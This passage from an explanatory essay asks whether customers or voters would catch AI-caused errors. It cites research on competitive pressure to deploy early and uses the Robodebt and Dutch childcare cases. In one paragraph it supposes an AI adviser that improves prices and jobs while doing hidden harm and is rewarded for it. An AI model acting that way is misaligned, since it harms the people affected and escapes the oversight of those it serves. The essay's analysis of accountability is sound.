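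The result depends on the assumption that coming first is extremely valuable. If customers could tell which systems were safe and refused to buy the others, companies would gain more from caution, as Waymo did. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) concludes that competition can make companies deploy AI too early, especially when their technologies are similar, but can also make them wait too long in order to learn from a rival's experiments. Similar technologies also make correlated errors more likely, so the conditions that encourage early deployment may also leave fewer sound alternatives when something goes wrong.

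Some evidence suggests that competitive pressure on AI developers is real. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less careful competitors. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted safety measures, but there is limited evidence that these work in the long term. To measure how much risk competition adds, researchers would need to observe the same developers with more and fewer rivals, which this evidence does not do.

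### Would voters notice sooner?

Governments' record with automated systems gives little reason to think that voters would catch AI-caused errors earlier than customers do. From 2016, Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple automation, not AI, to estimate welfare recipients' fortnightly income by averaging their annual income, and then sent people demands to repay benefits. The government wrongly claimed money from more than 400,000 people, many of whom knew at once that the figures were wrong. Voters nevertheless re-elected the government in May 2019. It abandoned the averaging method that November, when it was about to lose a court case.

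In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly ordered thousands of families to repay large sums. From 2013 the tax authority used a learning algorithm to help choose which claims to check for fraud, but harsh laws and human decisions also caused much of the harm. Journalists, lawyers and members of parliament exposed the scandal over several years, and the government resigned in January 2021. Two months later the prime minister's party won the most seats again, and he stayed in office.

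In both cases most voters were unaffected, and those who suffered were too few to decide an election. An error that made life slightly worse for everyone would not be much easier to catch, because voters could not know how the economy or the hospitals would have fared without the AI's advice. Voters who judge a government on prices and jobs would also reward an adviser that improved both while doing hidden harm, much as shareholders reward one that raises profit.

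People harmed by a government can often vote against it, while a pedestrian hit by a robotaxi may never have been a customer of the company and so may have no business to withdraw. Outsiders can also force a government to open its files more easily than they can force a company to. One senator's request led to the release of almost 100 pages of emails and messages about the Medicare breach, including those that showed how long officials had taken to respond. When Hugging Face, as the victim of an attack, asked OpenAI for the records of OpenAI's agents, OpenAI could decline.
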